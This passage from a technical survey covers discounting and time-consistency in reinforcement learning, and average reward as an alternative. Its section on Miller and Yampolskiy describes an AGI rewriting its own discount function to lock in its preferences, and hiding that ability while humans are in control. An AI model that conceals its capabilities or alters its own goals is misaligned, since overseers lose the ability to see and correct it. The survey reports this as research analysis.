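The same argument holds for any survival function, not only the hyperbola. If the agent is running on day *s*, the chance that it will be running on a later day *t* is S(t)/S(s), so the original weights for all later dates are divided by the same number, S(s). For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) starts from a gamma prior. Surviving for a time *t* leaves the prior's shape parameter unchanged and adds *t* to its rate parameter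 (the inverse of the scale), so the expected hazard falls as the agent gets older. The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues makes the same kind of update, one step at a time.

The mean hazard can actually return to 0.2, but a consistent agent allows for this from the start. Suppose the operator will move the agent to a new server of unknown quality on day 30. At day 0, the chance that the agent will be running on day 31 is then 1/7 × 1/1.2 ≈ 0.119, so the 110 units are worth 13.1. The 100 units on day 30 are worth 14.3, so the agent plans to take them, and it does so when day 30 arrives.

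An agent that updates becomes more patient the longer it runs. On day 0, a reward loses half its weight if it is delayed by 5 days, while on day 30 it loses half its weight if it is delayed by 35 days. Given a choice between 100 units today and 110 tomorrow, the agent takes the 100 on day 0 but waits for the 110 on day 30. These are separate choices, one between days 0 and 1 and the other between days 30 and 31, and the agent's original plan already includes both decisions. Schultheis and colleagues write that with a hyperbolic discount "preferences among options may change", which is true here in the sense that the agent chooses differently on the two days.

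This also affects how to interpret human choices. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but reverse that preference 30 days later. Suppose an experimenter asks someone on a single day to choose between \$100 today and \$110 tomorrow, and between \$100 in 30 days and \$110 in 31 days. The answers can't show whether the person will change plans, because someone who updates on survival and someone who restarts their discount function both choose the \$100 today and the \$110 in 31 days. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to ask again on day 30.

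An agent that survives gains evidence about the risk that its run will end. That evidence is irrelevant if the designer chose a hyperbolic discount only because they want reward sooner. The designer then has to decide whether each weight applies to a fixed date or to a delay from the present. Unless the discount is exponential, only weights on fixed dates let the agent keep to its plan.

### Naive, resolute and sophisticated policies

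When an agent's weights are inconsistent, the best policy is unclear because the agent judges the same policy differently on different days. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study how much an observer can learn about an agent's preferences from its behaviour. To do this, they define three kinds of policy, which closely match three types of person that Strotz had described.

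Their example is a person who can buy a gym membership for 1 unit, then exercise at a cost of 16, then enjoy a benefit of 30. Instead of buying or exercising, the person can go home, which yields nothing and ends the matter. The discount is a sliding hyperbola with κ = 1. At the start, the whole sequence is worth

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

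A resolute policy maximises the return under the agent's original weights throughout the run, even when the agent's later weights would favour something else. In the example, the resolute person buys the membership and exercises. Strotz called this type pre-committed.

At each step, an agent with a naive policy works out the best plan under its current discount weights and takes the first action, assuming it will carry out the rest. The person who buys the membership and then goes home is naive in this sense, as is the agent that waits forever in the stopping problem.

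A sophisticated policy takes the action that is best by the current weights, given what the agent will actually do later. The sophisticated person foresees going home after buying the membership, so does not buy it.

| Policy | Gym, valued at the start | Stopping problem with a two-step window |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 2/3 |
| Naive | −1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 1/2 or 2/3 |

Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting all three definitions pick out the ordinary optimal policies.

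An agent that updates on survival follows the resolute policy, because it always ranks its options by the original weights times a constant. If the κ of 1 in the gym example came from an unknown hazard, κ would fall to 1/2 after one step. Exercising would then be worth −16 + 30/1.5 = 4, and the person would exercise as planned.

A resolute agent needs to know how many steps have passed since the run began. Skalse and Abate give an example, again with κ = 1, where an agent must choose between 2 units now and 3 units one step later. If the run starts at this choice, the agent takes the 2 units, because the 3 are worth only 1.5. If it reaches the choice after two steps, the weights from the start of the run make the options worth 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make both choices. In tasks of limited length, naive and sophisticated policies can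 depend on the state alone, because the agent gives the same delays the same weights every time it reaches a state.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, prefer sophisticated policies to resolute ones. They argue that a resolute agent commits to its initial plan, but over a long run events may differ from what it expected. They add that the standard method of working backwards from the last step does not find the resolute policy.

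Both objections are weak when the discount is the only source of inconsistency. A resolute policy specifies an action for every possible history, even unlikely ones, so surprises make it fail only if the agent's model of the world was wrong. The backward calculation also works once the agent treats the date as part of the state. The objections are stronger for some other objectives that Lesmana and Pun consider, such as a portfolio's average gain minus a penalty for its variance.

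Their remaining point, about whose preferences should count, applies to an agent that acts for a person and should keep its plan open for review. If that person's priorities really change, it isn't obvious that the first day's weights should decide everything. The designer of the pump agent doesn't have this problem, because the company wants as much reward as possible over an uncertain running time, and the resolute policy delivers that.

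### When sophisticated policies exist, and how many there are

A sophisticated policy has to be the best response to itself. Such a policy might not exist, but it always does if the task has a maximum length. The agent can plan backward from the last possible step, where it has no later choices to predict and chooses the best action. It then finds the best action at the step before, given that last action, and continues back to the start. Skalse and Abate use this method to prove that every such task has a sophisticated policy that depends only on the current state and uses no randomness.

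An endless run has no last step to work backwards from. Lattimore and Hutter treat it as a game with a separate player for each step. Each player chooses one action and values the outcome by the weights of that step. A sophisticated policy is then a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that after any history, no player can gain by changing only their own action. They prove that at least one such policy exists for any discount if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the expected value of the distant future shrinks to zero. Their proof cuts the problem off after a fixed number of steps and finds an equilibrium of the shortened problem by working backwards. As the cut-off moves further away, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a policy that is an equilibrium of the endless problem.

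The policies in this theorem may depend on the whole history, and sometimes they have to. In an example that Skalse and Abate call Tempt, an agent can take 1 unit and return to the same choice two steps later with 99% probability, or set off towards a reward of 100 that arrives 29 steps later. With κ = 1, the 100 is worth 3.33. Always taking the single unit is not sophisticated, because that stream is worth only 3.01 and the agent would do better to set off. Always setting off at once is not sophisticated either, because taking one unit first is worth about 4.1.

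Sophisticated policies in Tempt have to randomise only if they ignore the past, although Skalse and Abate conclude that all of them must. Suppose the agent counts its visits and follows the rule of setting off on visits 34, 68, 102 and so on. (It reaches the later visits only if it fails to set off on the 34th.) When it is due to set off, doing so is worth 3.333, slightly more than the 3.326 from waiting for the next such visit. On every other visit, taking the unit and carrying on is worth at least 3.337, which is more than setting off. The agent therefore never has a reason to break its rule, which involves no randomness. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem would lead one to expect this, since its equilibrium policies are all deterministic.

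*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covers endless runs in which the agent's policy depends only on the current state. A deterministic equilibrium policy may not exist, but a randomised one does if the discount weights have a finite sum, the rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly enough with the agent's action, and the set of actions meets a technical condition. With exponential discounting, by contrast, randomising never improves on the best deterministic policy.

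Bayraktar et al. also criticise Fedus et al. and Schultheis et al. for designing algorithms that compute policies the agent won't keep to. This criticism is fair for any agent that restarts a non-exponential discount, but not for one that updates on its survival, because its later choices agree with its first plan.

In continuous time, existence can fail altogether. Hernández and Possamaï cite a stopping problem that has no equilibrium.

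#### Several equilibria with different payoffs

When sophisticated policies exist, there may be several, and some may be better than others. In the stopping problem, Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two for the agent with the two-step window. One is to stop at every even step, so the agent stops at step 0 and collects 1/2. The other is to stop at every odd step, so the agent waits once and collects 2/3. The agent has no reason to deviate from either policy, because waiting is better if it will stop at the next step, and if it won't, stopping now is the only way to get anything inside its window.

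Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent could choose the better equilibrium at step 0, since it moves first. But the agent at step 1 could reason the same way and switch to the rule for even steps, which would give it 3/4 at step 2 instead of 2/3 at step 1. If the agent can choose again at every step, it is back to waiting forever. The sophisticated policy works only if something outside the agent's preferences determines which equilibrium it follows.

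In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can take 1/2 unit immediately or move on to a second choice, between 1 unit right away and 2 units a step later. With κ = 1, the agent is indifferent when it reaches the second choice, but at the start it prefers the 2 units, which are worth 2/3 to it then, while the single unit is worth 1/2. One sophisticated policy takes the 2 units at the second choice and another takes the single unit, so their payoffs differ. A policy that picks each action half the time at both choices isn't sophisticated. Skalse and Abate get a unique answer by requiring the agent to mix equally between actions when they are tied, and only then. This rule fixes examples with ties in tasks of limited length, but it would not help in the stopping problem, where the agent's options are never tied.

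According to Hernández and Possamaï, Nicolas Vieille and Jörgen Weibull showed that problems with non-exponential discounting and no end date usually have several solutions with different payoffs. Hernández and Possamaï prove that the solution is unique for a class of continuous-time problems with a fixed end date, where the agent cannot influence the size of the random fluctuations. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of uniqueness as one more reason to use consistent discount weights, which avoid the problem.

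A designer also can't always reproduce a sophisticated policy by choosing a different discount. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case where the sophisticated policy doesn't maximise the discounted return for any single list of weights, so an engineer needs different learning algorithms too. Lesmana and Pun improve the policy from the last step backwards, because a change that is better by a late step's weights can make the whole plan worse by an earlier step's weights. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) trained an agent to manage a portfolio. The policies it learned varied notably more between training runs under a non-exponential discount than under an exponential one.

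### Discounts that are nearly consistent

Real programs round their numbers and cut off their calculations, so their weights are rarely consistent to the last decimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small departures do little harm. They measure the distance *D* between the weights of two days by adding up the absolute differences over all dates that still lie ahead on the later day. The regret is the value of the best plan at the start minus the value of what a naive agent actually does, both by the day-0 weights. It satisfies

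$$\text{regret} \;\le\; D(d_0, d_T) + \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} D(d_k, d_{k+1}),$$

where *T* is the date after which the original plan has no more value to collect. (If that value only fades away, *T* is the date when it falls below some small ε, and the bound grows by ε.)

An agent with γ = 0.99 that makes a new plan every day and ignores everything more than 458 days ahead has a 459-day window. Each day one new date enters the window, with a weight of at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.01 on the day-0 scale, and this weight shrinks with each new date. These daily changes add up to less than 1, and the total difference between the first day's weights and the last day's is also less than 1. The regret is therefore less than 2 units, when the agent could collect up to 100. With the two-step window of the stopping problem, each new date enters with the full weight of 1, and the bound is larger than anything the agent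 could earn.

This comparison requires the weights to be on a common scale. A sliding exponential discount is consistent, but its weights on successive days are a distance of 1 apart. Multiplying the weights of day *k* by $\gamma^k$ removes this difference.

Small changes in an agent's discount weights can also add up over a long run. To show that their bound is nearly as tight as possible, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to today's reward and equal weight to every later day up to a fixed end date. The agent can begin to collect a steady income on any day, and the income is very slightly higher the later it begins. By its own weights, it loses nothing by skipping today, so each day it decides to begin tomorrow. Although its weights change for only one date each day, by the end it has lost almost all of the income.

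### Whether an agent would repair its own discount

A sophisticated agent that foresees its own change of mind has a reason to prevent it. If it can rewrite its own program, it could prevent the change by altering its discount function. One might therefore expect any sufficiently capable agent to end up with consistent preferences, whatever discount function its designers gave it.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) examines this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. In the paper's example, an agent with a sliding hyperbola and κ = 1 knows on Monday that it will have to choose between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it will take the 16. The agent would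 give up to 2 units on Monday to ensure that it waits on Tuesday.

Miller and Yampolskiy propose that the agent replace its weight of 1/(1+t) for a delay of *t* by

$$\frac{1}{1+t+m},$$

where *m* is the number of periods since the change. On Tuesday *m* is 1, the two options are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits. Each date now keeps the weight that it had on Monday, so the repaired discount satisfies the rescaling theorem with every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1. The agent has not become an exponential discounter. It still has a hyperbola, but one that starts on a fixed date, and it makes the same choices as an agent that began on Monday with an unknown hazard of mean 1 and updated on survival.

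The repair preserves the preferences the agent has when it makes the change, which may differ from its designer's. An agent that first gains access to its own program on Tuesday will make Tuesday's weights permanent and take the 16 units. Likewise, if the person in the gym example could make the change only after buying the membership, they would make sure they went home.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make the repair:

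- Its creators may have blocked changes to its goals, to protect goals that they consider safe.
- It may dislike changing its goals, even when the change would serve some of them.
- It may find another way to bind itself, for example by leaving its later self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information.
- It may put off the change while humans are in control, so as not to reveal that it can modify itself.
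- It may have something more urgent to do, such as capturing resources that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach.
- It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time, because clocks run differently at high speeds and near large masses.

The last two are speculative and would matter only to a system operating on an astronomical scale. The first is realistic, since a designer worried about an agent rewriting its goals would block this kind of change. The agent would then keep whatever inconsistency it started with.

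When rewards are money, a market can also help an agent keep to its plan. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At 1% interest a day, 110 units tomorrow are worth 108.9 today, so the agent should wait for the 110 rather than take 100 now, and borrow against it if it wants to spend sooner. This works only for rewards that the agent can trade. The pump agent can't borrow against next month's water deliveries unless its reward is money.

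Miller and Yampolskiy mainly warn against assuming that a rational AGI must have preferences that are consistent over time. Economists call an agent rational if it can compare all its options without contradiction and picks the one it most prefers. This definition applies to the agent's preferences at one moment and doesn't require them to stay the same the next day. Consistency over time is therefore a separate assumption, and anyone who predicts an AGI's behaviour from a discounted sum with a constant γ has made it, perhaps without noticing.

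Miller and Yampolskiy go further and write that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would "almost certainly be time-inconsistent", because most ways of discounting are. This claim is much less secure. Most possible sliding discounts are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which ones a given training process is likely to produce. A discount also doesn't have to be sliding, and weights attached to dates are consistent whatever their shape. They offer no experiments on the question.

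They advise programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to pick a time-consistent one. The rescaling theorem makes this easier because the programmer isn't limited to a constant γ. An agent with a clock can use any survival function that fits its designer's beliefs about its running time, as long as it divides the remaining weights by S(s) on day *s* instead of starting the function again from the beginning.

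## Planning without a discount

A survival function gives less weight to later rewards only because the agent may have stopped by then. The designer still values an hour of pumping ten years from now as much as an hour today. Some philosophers and economists defend equal weights for all times on moral grounds, but a designer also needs to know whether an agent can plan with them, which depends mostly on whether the run ends.

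### Runs that end

If the pump agent will run for exactly 1,000 hours, weighting every hour equally works. With finitely many actions and sensor readings, there are finitely many ways to behave in 1,000 hours, and each has a finite expected total reward, so at least one is best. The weights also stay the same as the agent ages, so it keeps to its plan. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats a known lifetime as the easy case but adds that designers rarely know the lifetime, since people often decide how long to run an agent based on how well it does.

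The agent can also weight all rewards equally when its stopping time is random, as long as its model includes the chance of stopping. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) argues that this form is often preferable to a discount. A constant chance of stopping gives the same result as a constant γ, but the chance can also differ between states and be zero in some. If the operator never switches the pump agent off during an overhaul, the designer can set the chance of stopping to zero for those states, which a constant γ can't express.

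Equal weights also suit tasks with a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a corridor of six squares with the goal at one end, where every step has a positive cost until the agent stops at the goal. Any policy that never reaches the goal has an infinite total cost, so the lowest-cost policy must reach it. A discount can remove this guarantee. Suppose each of the five steps towards the goal has a cost of 3 and each step pushing against the far wall has a cost of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is 12.3 for walking to the goal and 10 for staying at the wall forever, so the agent stays. It walks to the goal only if the discount factor is above about 0.92.

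The calculation is harder without a discount, however. Suppose an agent can stop and collect 1 unit, or wait for nothing and face the same choice again. The value *V* of this situation has to satisfy

$$V = \max(1,\ \gamma V).$$

The only solution with γ = 0.9 is *V* = 1, but with γ = 1 every *V* ≥ 1 is a solution, so an algorithm that starts from an estimate of 100 will never correct it.

### Runs that never end

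Without a discount, a policy that earns 2 units an hour forever has the same infinite total as one that earns 1. Some reward sequences have no total. If an agent alternately gains and loses 1 unit, its running total switches between 1 and 0 forever. A designer could instead prefer the policy whose running total eventually stays ahead, a criterion economists call overtaking. This ranks 2 units an hour above 1, but it can't rank two policies if each running total keeps passing the other.

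*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which every policy has a finite total reward but no policy is best. The agent receives nothing until it switches from one action to another, and switching at step *k* earns it a single reward of (k−1)/k. An agent that runs for 10 steps does best to switch at step 10, which earns 0.9, and one that runs for 1,000 steps can earn 0.999 by switching at its last step. An agent with no last step can always earn more by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it earns nothing.

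Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the two-step window also waits forever, but only because its window keeps moving. An agent that weights all times equally has consistent weights, but it fails because the best policy it is looking for doesn't exist.

The philosopher John Pollock described the same predicament in 1983. An immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves forever. Whenever she opens it, she would have done better to wait, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

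How much this matters depends on how good the reward can get. Hutter's agent can never get more than 1, so it loses at most 1% if it switches at step 100. If the wine's quality grows without limit, any date the owner picks is far worse than some later one. A discount gives her a best date, but that date depends entirely on which discount she uses. If the wine is worth *k* units after *k* years, she should drink it after about 100 years with γ = 0.99 a year, and after about 1,000 with γ = 0.999. This is sensible if γ stands for a real risk that the bottle will break, but otherwise choosing γ is as arbitrary as choosing the date directly.

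In the third example in Hutter's 2003 paper, labelled "Immortal agents are lazy", an agent earns *l* days of holiday by working for √*l* days in a row. Only holidays bring reward. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 days and then rest for 100, while one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. As the lifetime grows, so does the first stretch of work, and in the limit the agent works forever.

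This problem does have excellent policies for an endless lifetime. The agent could work 1 day and take 1 day of holiday, work 2 and take 4, work 3 and take 9, and so on. After 100 rounds it would have spent 98.5% of its time on holiday, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. The failure comes from taking the best plan for a finite lifetime and letting that lifetime grow without limit. A designer who doesn't know the lifetime and enters a huge number gets nearly the same result. With a lifetime of 10¹² days, the agent works for about the first million days, so its owner sees no reward for more than 2,700 years.

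### Why no score can treat all times equally

A different way of adding up rewards might seem to avoid these problems. Two results from economics limit what it could achieve. They concern endless streams of rewards and two conditions on how to rank them:

- *Equal treatment*: exchanging the rewards of two dates makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- *The Pareto condition*: if one stream pays at least as much as another at every step, and more at some step, it is better.

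In 1965, Peter Diamond proved that no complete, continuous ranking of such streams meets both conditions. A ranking is continuous if a small enough change to all the rewards at once never reverses a strict preference. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no ranking based on giving each stream a number meets both conditions, even if the reward at each step can only be 0 or 1.

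To see why, list the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order as $q_1, q_2, q_3$ and so on. For any real number *x* between 0 and 1, let the stream $A_x$ give a reward of 1 at step *n* if $q_n$ is less than *x*, and 0 otherwise. Let $B_x$ be the same stream with a single 0 changed to 1. By the Pareto condition, $B_x$ has a higher score than $A_x$, so there is a gap between their scores.

Now take a larger number *y*. The stream $A_y$ pays 1 wherever $A_x$ does, and at infinitely many other steps. Under equal treatment, moving the extra unit in $B_x$ to one of those steps doesn't change its score. $A_y$ scores higher than the rearranged stream by the Pareto condition, so the gap for *y* lies entirely above the gap for *x*. Every real number between 0 and 1 would therefore need its own gap on the number line, overlapping no other, and every gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers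 than fractions, so no such score exists.

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a score, so their designers have to give up one of the conditions. Discounting violates equal treatment. Average reward satisfies it but violates the Pareto condition, since an extra 10 units on one day leaves the long-run average unchanged.

In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a ranking that isn't a numerical score can satisfy both conditions. His proof uses the axiom of choice to show that such a ranking exists, without constructing it. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so Svensson's result is of little use to a programmer.

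These theorems cover all possible streams of 0s and 1s. A particular decision problem may produce far fewer streams, in which case the conditions may be compatible.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

If a problem has finitely many states and actions, some policy always achieves the highest possible average reward. This result doesn't cover Hutter's waiting agent because the agent's reward depends on how long it has waited, so the problem needs a new state for every step.

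The drawback of averaging is that rewards in a finite opening stretch don't count. Hutter points out that an agent can behave in any way for the first *k* steps and optimally afterwards, and still achieve the best possible average if its early behaviour does no lasting damage. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same problem in terms of transient states, which an agent visits a limited number of times and then leaves for good. Rewards received there don't affect the average. In a task that ends, every state before the end is transient, so every policy has an average of zero.

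If the pump agent is sure to stop eventually, even at an unknown time, and earns nothing afterwards, its long-run average reward is zero whatever it does. Average reward makes sense for such an agent only as an approximation, when the run will last much longer than the effects of its actions.

David Blackwell introduced a criterion that, unlike the long-run average, takes early rewards into account. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. In 1962 he proved that every finite decision problem has such a policy.

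Suppose an agent can have 10 units now and nothing afterwards, or nothing for five steps and then 1 unit per step forever. The second option is worth

$$\gamma^5 + \gamma^6 + \gamma^7 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^5}{1-\gamma},$$

which is more than 10 once γ exceeds about 0.93. The agent should therefore wait for the steady income at every higher γ, and waiting is the Blackwell optimal policy. Average reward gives the same answer here, because the averages are 0 and 1.

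The two criteria give different results with a third option, which yields 10 units now and then 1 unit per step from step 20 onward.

| Option | Average reward | One-off part | Value at γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now, then nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 per step from step 5 | 1 | −5 | 5.9 | 15.5 | 95.1 |
| 10 now, then 1 per step from step 20 | 1 | −10 | 11.2 | 17.2 | 91.8 |

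Both options with a steady income have an average reward of 1, so average reward doesn't distinguish between them. The one that starts at step 5 brings in 15 more units of income because it starts 15 steps earlier. For every γ above about 0.966, that extra income is worth more than getting 10 now.

The column for the one-off part comes from a formula of Blackwell's. For γ close to 1, the discounted value of a policy is

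$$\frac{\text{average reward}}{1-\gamma} + \text{one-off part} + \text{an error that shrinks to zero}.$$

An income of 1 per step that starts at step 5 equals an endless income of 1 per step minus the five payments that the agent misses, so its one-off part is −5. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so the plan with the higher average ranks higher. If the averages are equal, the plan with the larger one-off part ranks higher.

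Using the one-off part to break ties between policies with equal averages still leaves some policies tied. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state problem in which two policies each collect 2 units in total and nothing afterwards. The policies have equal averages and equal one-off parts, but only the one that collects sooner is Blackwell optimal. In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a series of such tie-breakers and showed that a finite problem needs no more of them than it has states.

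In a problem with finitely many states and no chance, an agent that always takes the same action in a given state eventually receives a repeating sequence of rewards. Ranking these streams by their average, then by their one-off part, satisfies both equal treatment and the Pareto condition. Swapping the rewards on two days doesn't change a stream's rank, and adding 10 units on one day raises the one-off part by 10. The impossibility theorems don't apply here because they concern a wider set of streams, most of which never repeat.

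Blackwell optimality also determines when the pump agent should do its overhaul, which loses 10 units of water and then adds 0.2 an hour. Average reward is the same whether the agent does the overhaul today or ten years from now. Delaying it by an hour gives up 0.2 units of water and slightly reduces the discounted value of the 10-unit loss. That reduction is smaller than the water given up whenever γ is above about 0.9804, so a Blackwell optimal agent does the overhaul immediately.

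In problems with infinitely many states, there may be no Blackwell optimal policy. For example, Hutter's waiting agent should switch at about step 10 if γ = 0.99 and at about step 100 if γ = 0.9999. The best time to switch keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for every γ near 1. In the limit, the agent again never collects the reward.

To use this theory, a designer has to find a γ above the critical value, which depends on how long actions take to produce reward. If the steady income in the example starts after 500 steps instead of five, γ has to exceed about 0.994 before the income is worth more than the 10 units. These delays are unknown while an agent is still learning. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe creates a numerical problem. With an average of 1 and γ = 0.99999999, the total is about 100 million. A program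 that keeps seven significant digits can't represent a difference of 5 units in that total, so it effectively compares only the averages and can't break ties between them.

### Is discounting a well-defined objective?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make a more radical case against discounting. They consider continuing tasks, in which the agent learns during one unbroken run. They also assume function approximation, which means the agent can't store a separate decision for every state and must use a more compact representation, such as a neural network, that can express only some of the possible policies.

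A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists when an agent can represent all policies, but may not when it can represent only some. Suppose the pump agent's network can't distinguish a worn pump from a new one, so it must overhaul both or neither. Overhauling might be worth 60 from the worn state and 70 from the new one, while doing nothing might be worth 40 and 80. Overhauling is then better from the worn state and doing nothing is better from the new one, so neither policy is optimal.

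To compare the two policies, the designer has to give each state a weight and combine the states' values into one number. Naik and colleagues discuss how to choose these weights. They argue that weighting only the agent's starting states gives too much importance to the beginning of a run that never ends. Arbitrary weights would need a justification from outside the task. The natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends in it under the policy being evaluated.

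With those weights, the discount factor drops out. Let *J* be the weighted average of the discounted values and $\bar r$ the average reward per step. The value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Now take the average of this equation over all the states the agent visits. The average of the rewards is $\bar r$. The next states have the same long-run shares as the current ones, so the average of their values is again *J*. Therefore

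$$J = \bar r + \gamma J, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

For any fixed γ, the policy with the highest *J* is the one with the highest average reward. The same holds for other weights on delays, as long as their sum is finite.

Even so, most discounted algorithms do not maximise average reward for every γ. Naik and colleagues use a small problem with a single decision, where going left pays 1 unit immediately and going right pays 2 units later. If both routes take five steps and return to the same decision, and the right-hand one pays on its last step, going left earns 0.2 per step on average and going right earns 0.4. With γ = 0.5, the average value over the states visited is 0.4 for always going left and 0.8 for always going right, as the formula requires. But an ordinary algorithm compares the values at the decision itself, which are 1.03 for left and 0.13 for right,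 so it goes left. It goes right only if γ is above about 0.84.

So γ has no effect on the objective *J* but a large effect on what common algorithms do. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers of continuing tasks should maximise average reward directly. They don't rule out using a discount as a tuning parameter inside an algorithm that maximises *J*.

#### How far the argument reaches

The argument is convincing for an agent that runs forever, or so long that its start hardly matters. It is much weaker if the discount comes from a risk of stopping. Suppose the pump agent starts in a known condition and has a fixed chance of stopping in each hour. Its discounted value from that condition is then its expected total reward. Each policy has a single such value, so the designer can rank all policies by it, including those of a network that confuses worn pumps with new ones. The discounted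 value gives the early hours more weight because the agent is more likely to be running then.

Dewanto and Gallagher accept much of the case for average reward but list some advantages of discounting. Discounted methods work without assuming which states the agent can return to, while average-reward methods usually have to know or assume this. Discounting with a γ above the critical value also takes transient states into account. For tasks that end, where every policy has an average reward of zero, they consider Blackwell optimality the right target.

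Other researchers have mostly accepted the argument. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites it as the reason for training its pricing programs on average reward. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, also accept it and describe another problem with values of γ near 1. As the horizon grows, the difference between a good and a bad action becomes tiny compared with the total value, and a network may not be precise enough to represent the difference. In the example with the steady incomes, the two options differ by about 3% at γ = 0.99 and by about 0.05% at γ = 0.9999.

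### Learning from average reward

To avoid infinite totals when valuing actions, an agent that maximises average reward keeps a running estimate of that average and subtracts it from every reward. The value of an action is the sum of these differences, which stays finite under suitable conditions because rewards above and below the average cancel out in the long run.

In the problem with two routes, an agent that always goes right receives an average reward of 0.4 per step. A single trip to the left yields a reward of 1 over five steps, in which the agent would normally receive 2. The trip is therefore worth −1 relative to the average, so the agent can identify it as a mistake without a discount factor.

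Anton Schwartz proposed an average-reward method for reinforcement learning in 1993, long before Naik and colleagues' paper, but such methods have never been as popular as discounted ones. *EVAL* (2025) suggests that a lack of successful algorithms may be the reason. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) also finds few that work with deep neural networks, and adapts a standard discounted algorithm to use average reward.

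One obstacle was that guarantees for discounted learning don't carry over to the undiscounted case. Many algorithms change the policy in small steps, using a bound on how far a step can go before it might make the policy worse. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, showed that the standard bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1, because the loss it allows grows without limit. They derived a new bound that replaces the horizon with the average number of steps the agent needs to reach a typical state. In tests on simulated robots, the resulting algorithm clearly outperformed its discounted counterpart on the hardest tasks.

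The number of steps needed to get from one state to another matters because it takes over the role of the discount. Without a discount, a planning algorithm's passes may not bring different sets of estimates any closer together. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how mixing can make up for this. A process mixes well if its starting state soon has little effect on its later states. Suppose that after any action, there is at least a probability β that the next state comes from one distribution shared by all states and actions. Each pass then shrinks the differences between estimates to at most 1−β times their previous size, so β = 0.1 gives the same bound as a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

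Many environments mix only if the agent moves around enough. Roger and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for straying too far from a reference policy that is known to mix well. For the water plant, this might be a routine that takes every pump in and out of service in turn. A stronger penalty speeds up learning but biases the result towards the routine, a trade-off much like the one in choosing γ. In their experiments, a good reference policy helped most where bottlenecks separated parts of the environment. Slow mixing still requires many samples. In the simplest setting, the number needed for their guarantee grows as 1/β⁵, so it rises 100,000-fold if β falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

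Kazemi and colleagues use average reward to train agents on requirements written in a formal language, limited to those that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "inspect every pump again and again, forever". Average reward suits these requirements because both are unaffected by what happens at the beginning. Their algorithm learns in one continuous run, without resets, and they report that it reliably found optimal policies where earlier methods failed. It can also maximise a separate average reward among the policies that satisfy the requirement.

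Their guarantee first required that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and the newer version relaxes this only slightly. A plant where a neglected pump can be repaired meets the condition, but one where a mistake destroys the pump permanently may not. This is a serious restriction for a learning agent. A method that ignores the opening stretch gives the agent no reason to be careful then unless the damage lasts, and the agent may learn that damage lasts only after causing it.

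*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress on average-reward learning but says that many fundamental statistical questions are still open. The practical case for average-reward learning is therefore less settled than the theoretical case made by Naik and colleagues.

### Horizons that grow with age

Hutter's 2006 paper proposes weighting the reward at age *k* by 1/k², a compromise between a constant γ and no discount. The weights have a finite sum, so every policy has a finite value when rewards are bounded. The weight for each date also stays fixed as the agent ages, so by Lattimore and Hutter's rescaling theorem the agent keeps to its plan.

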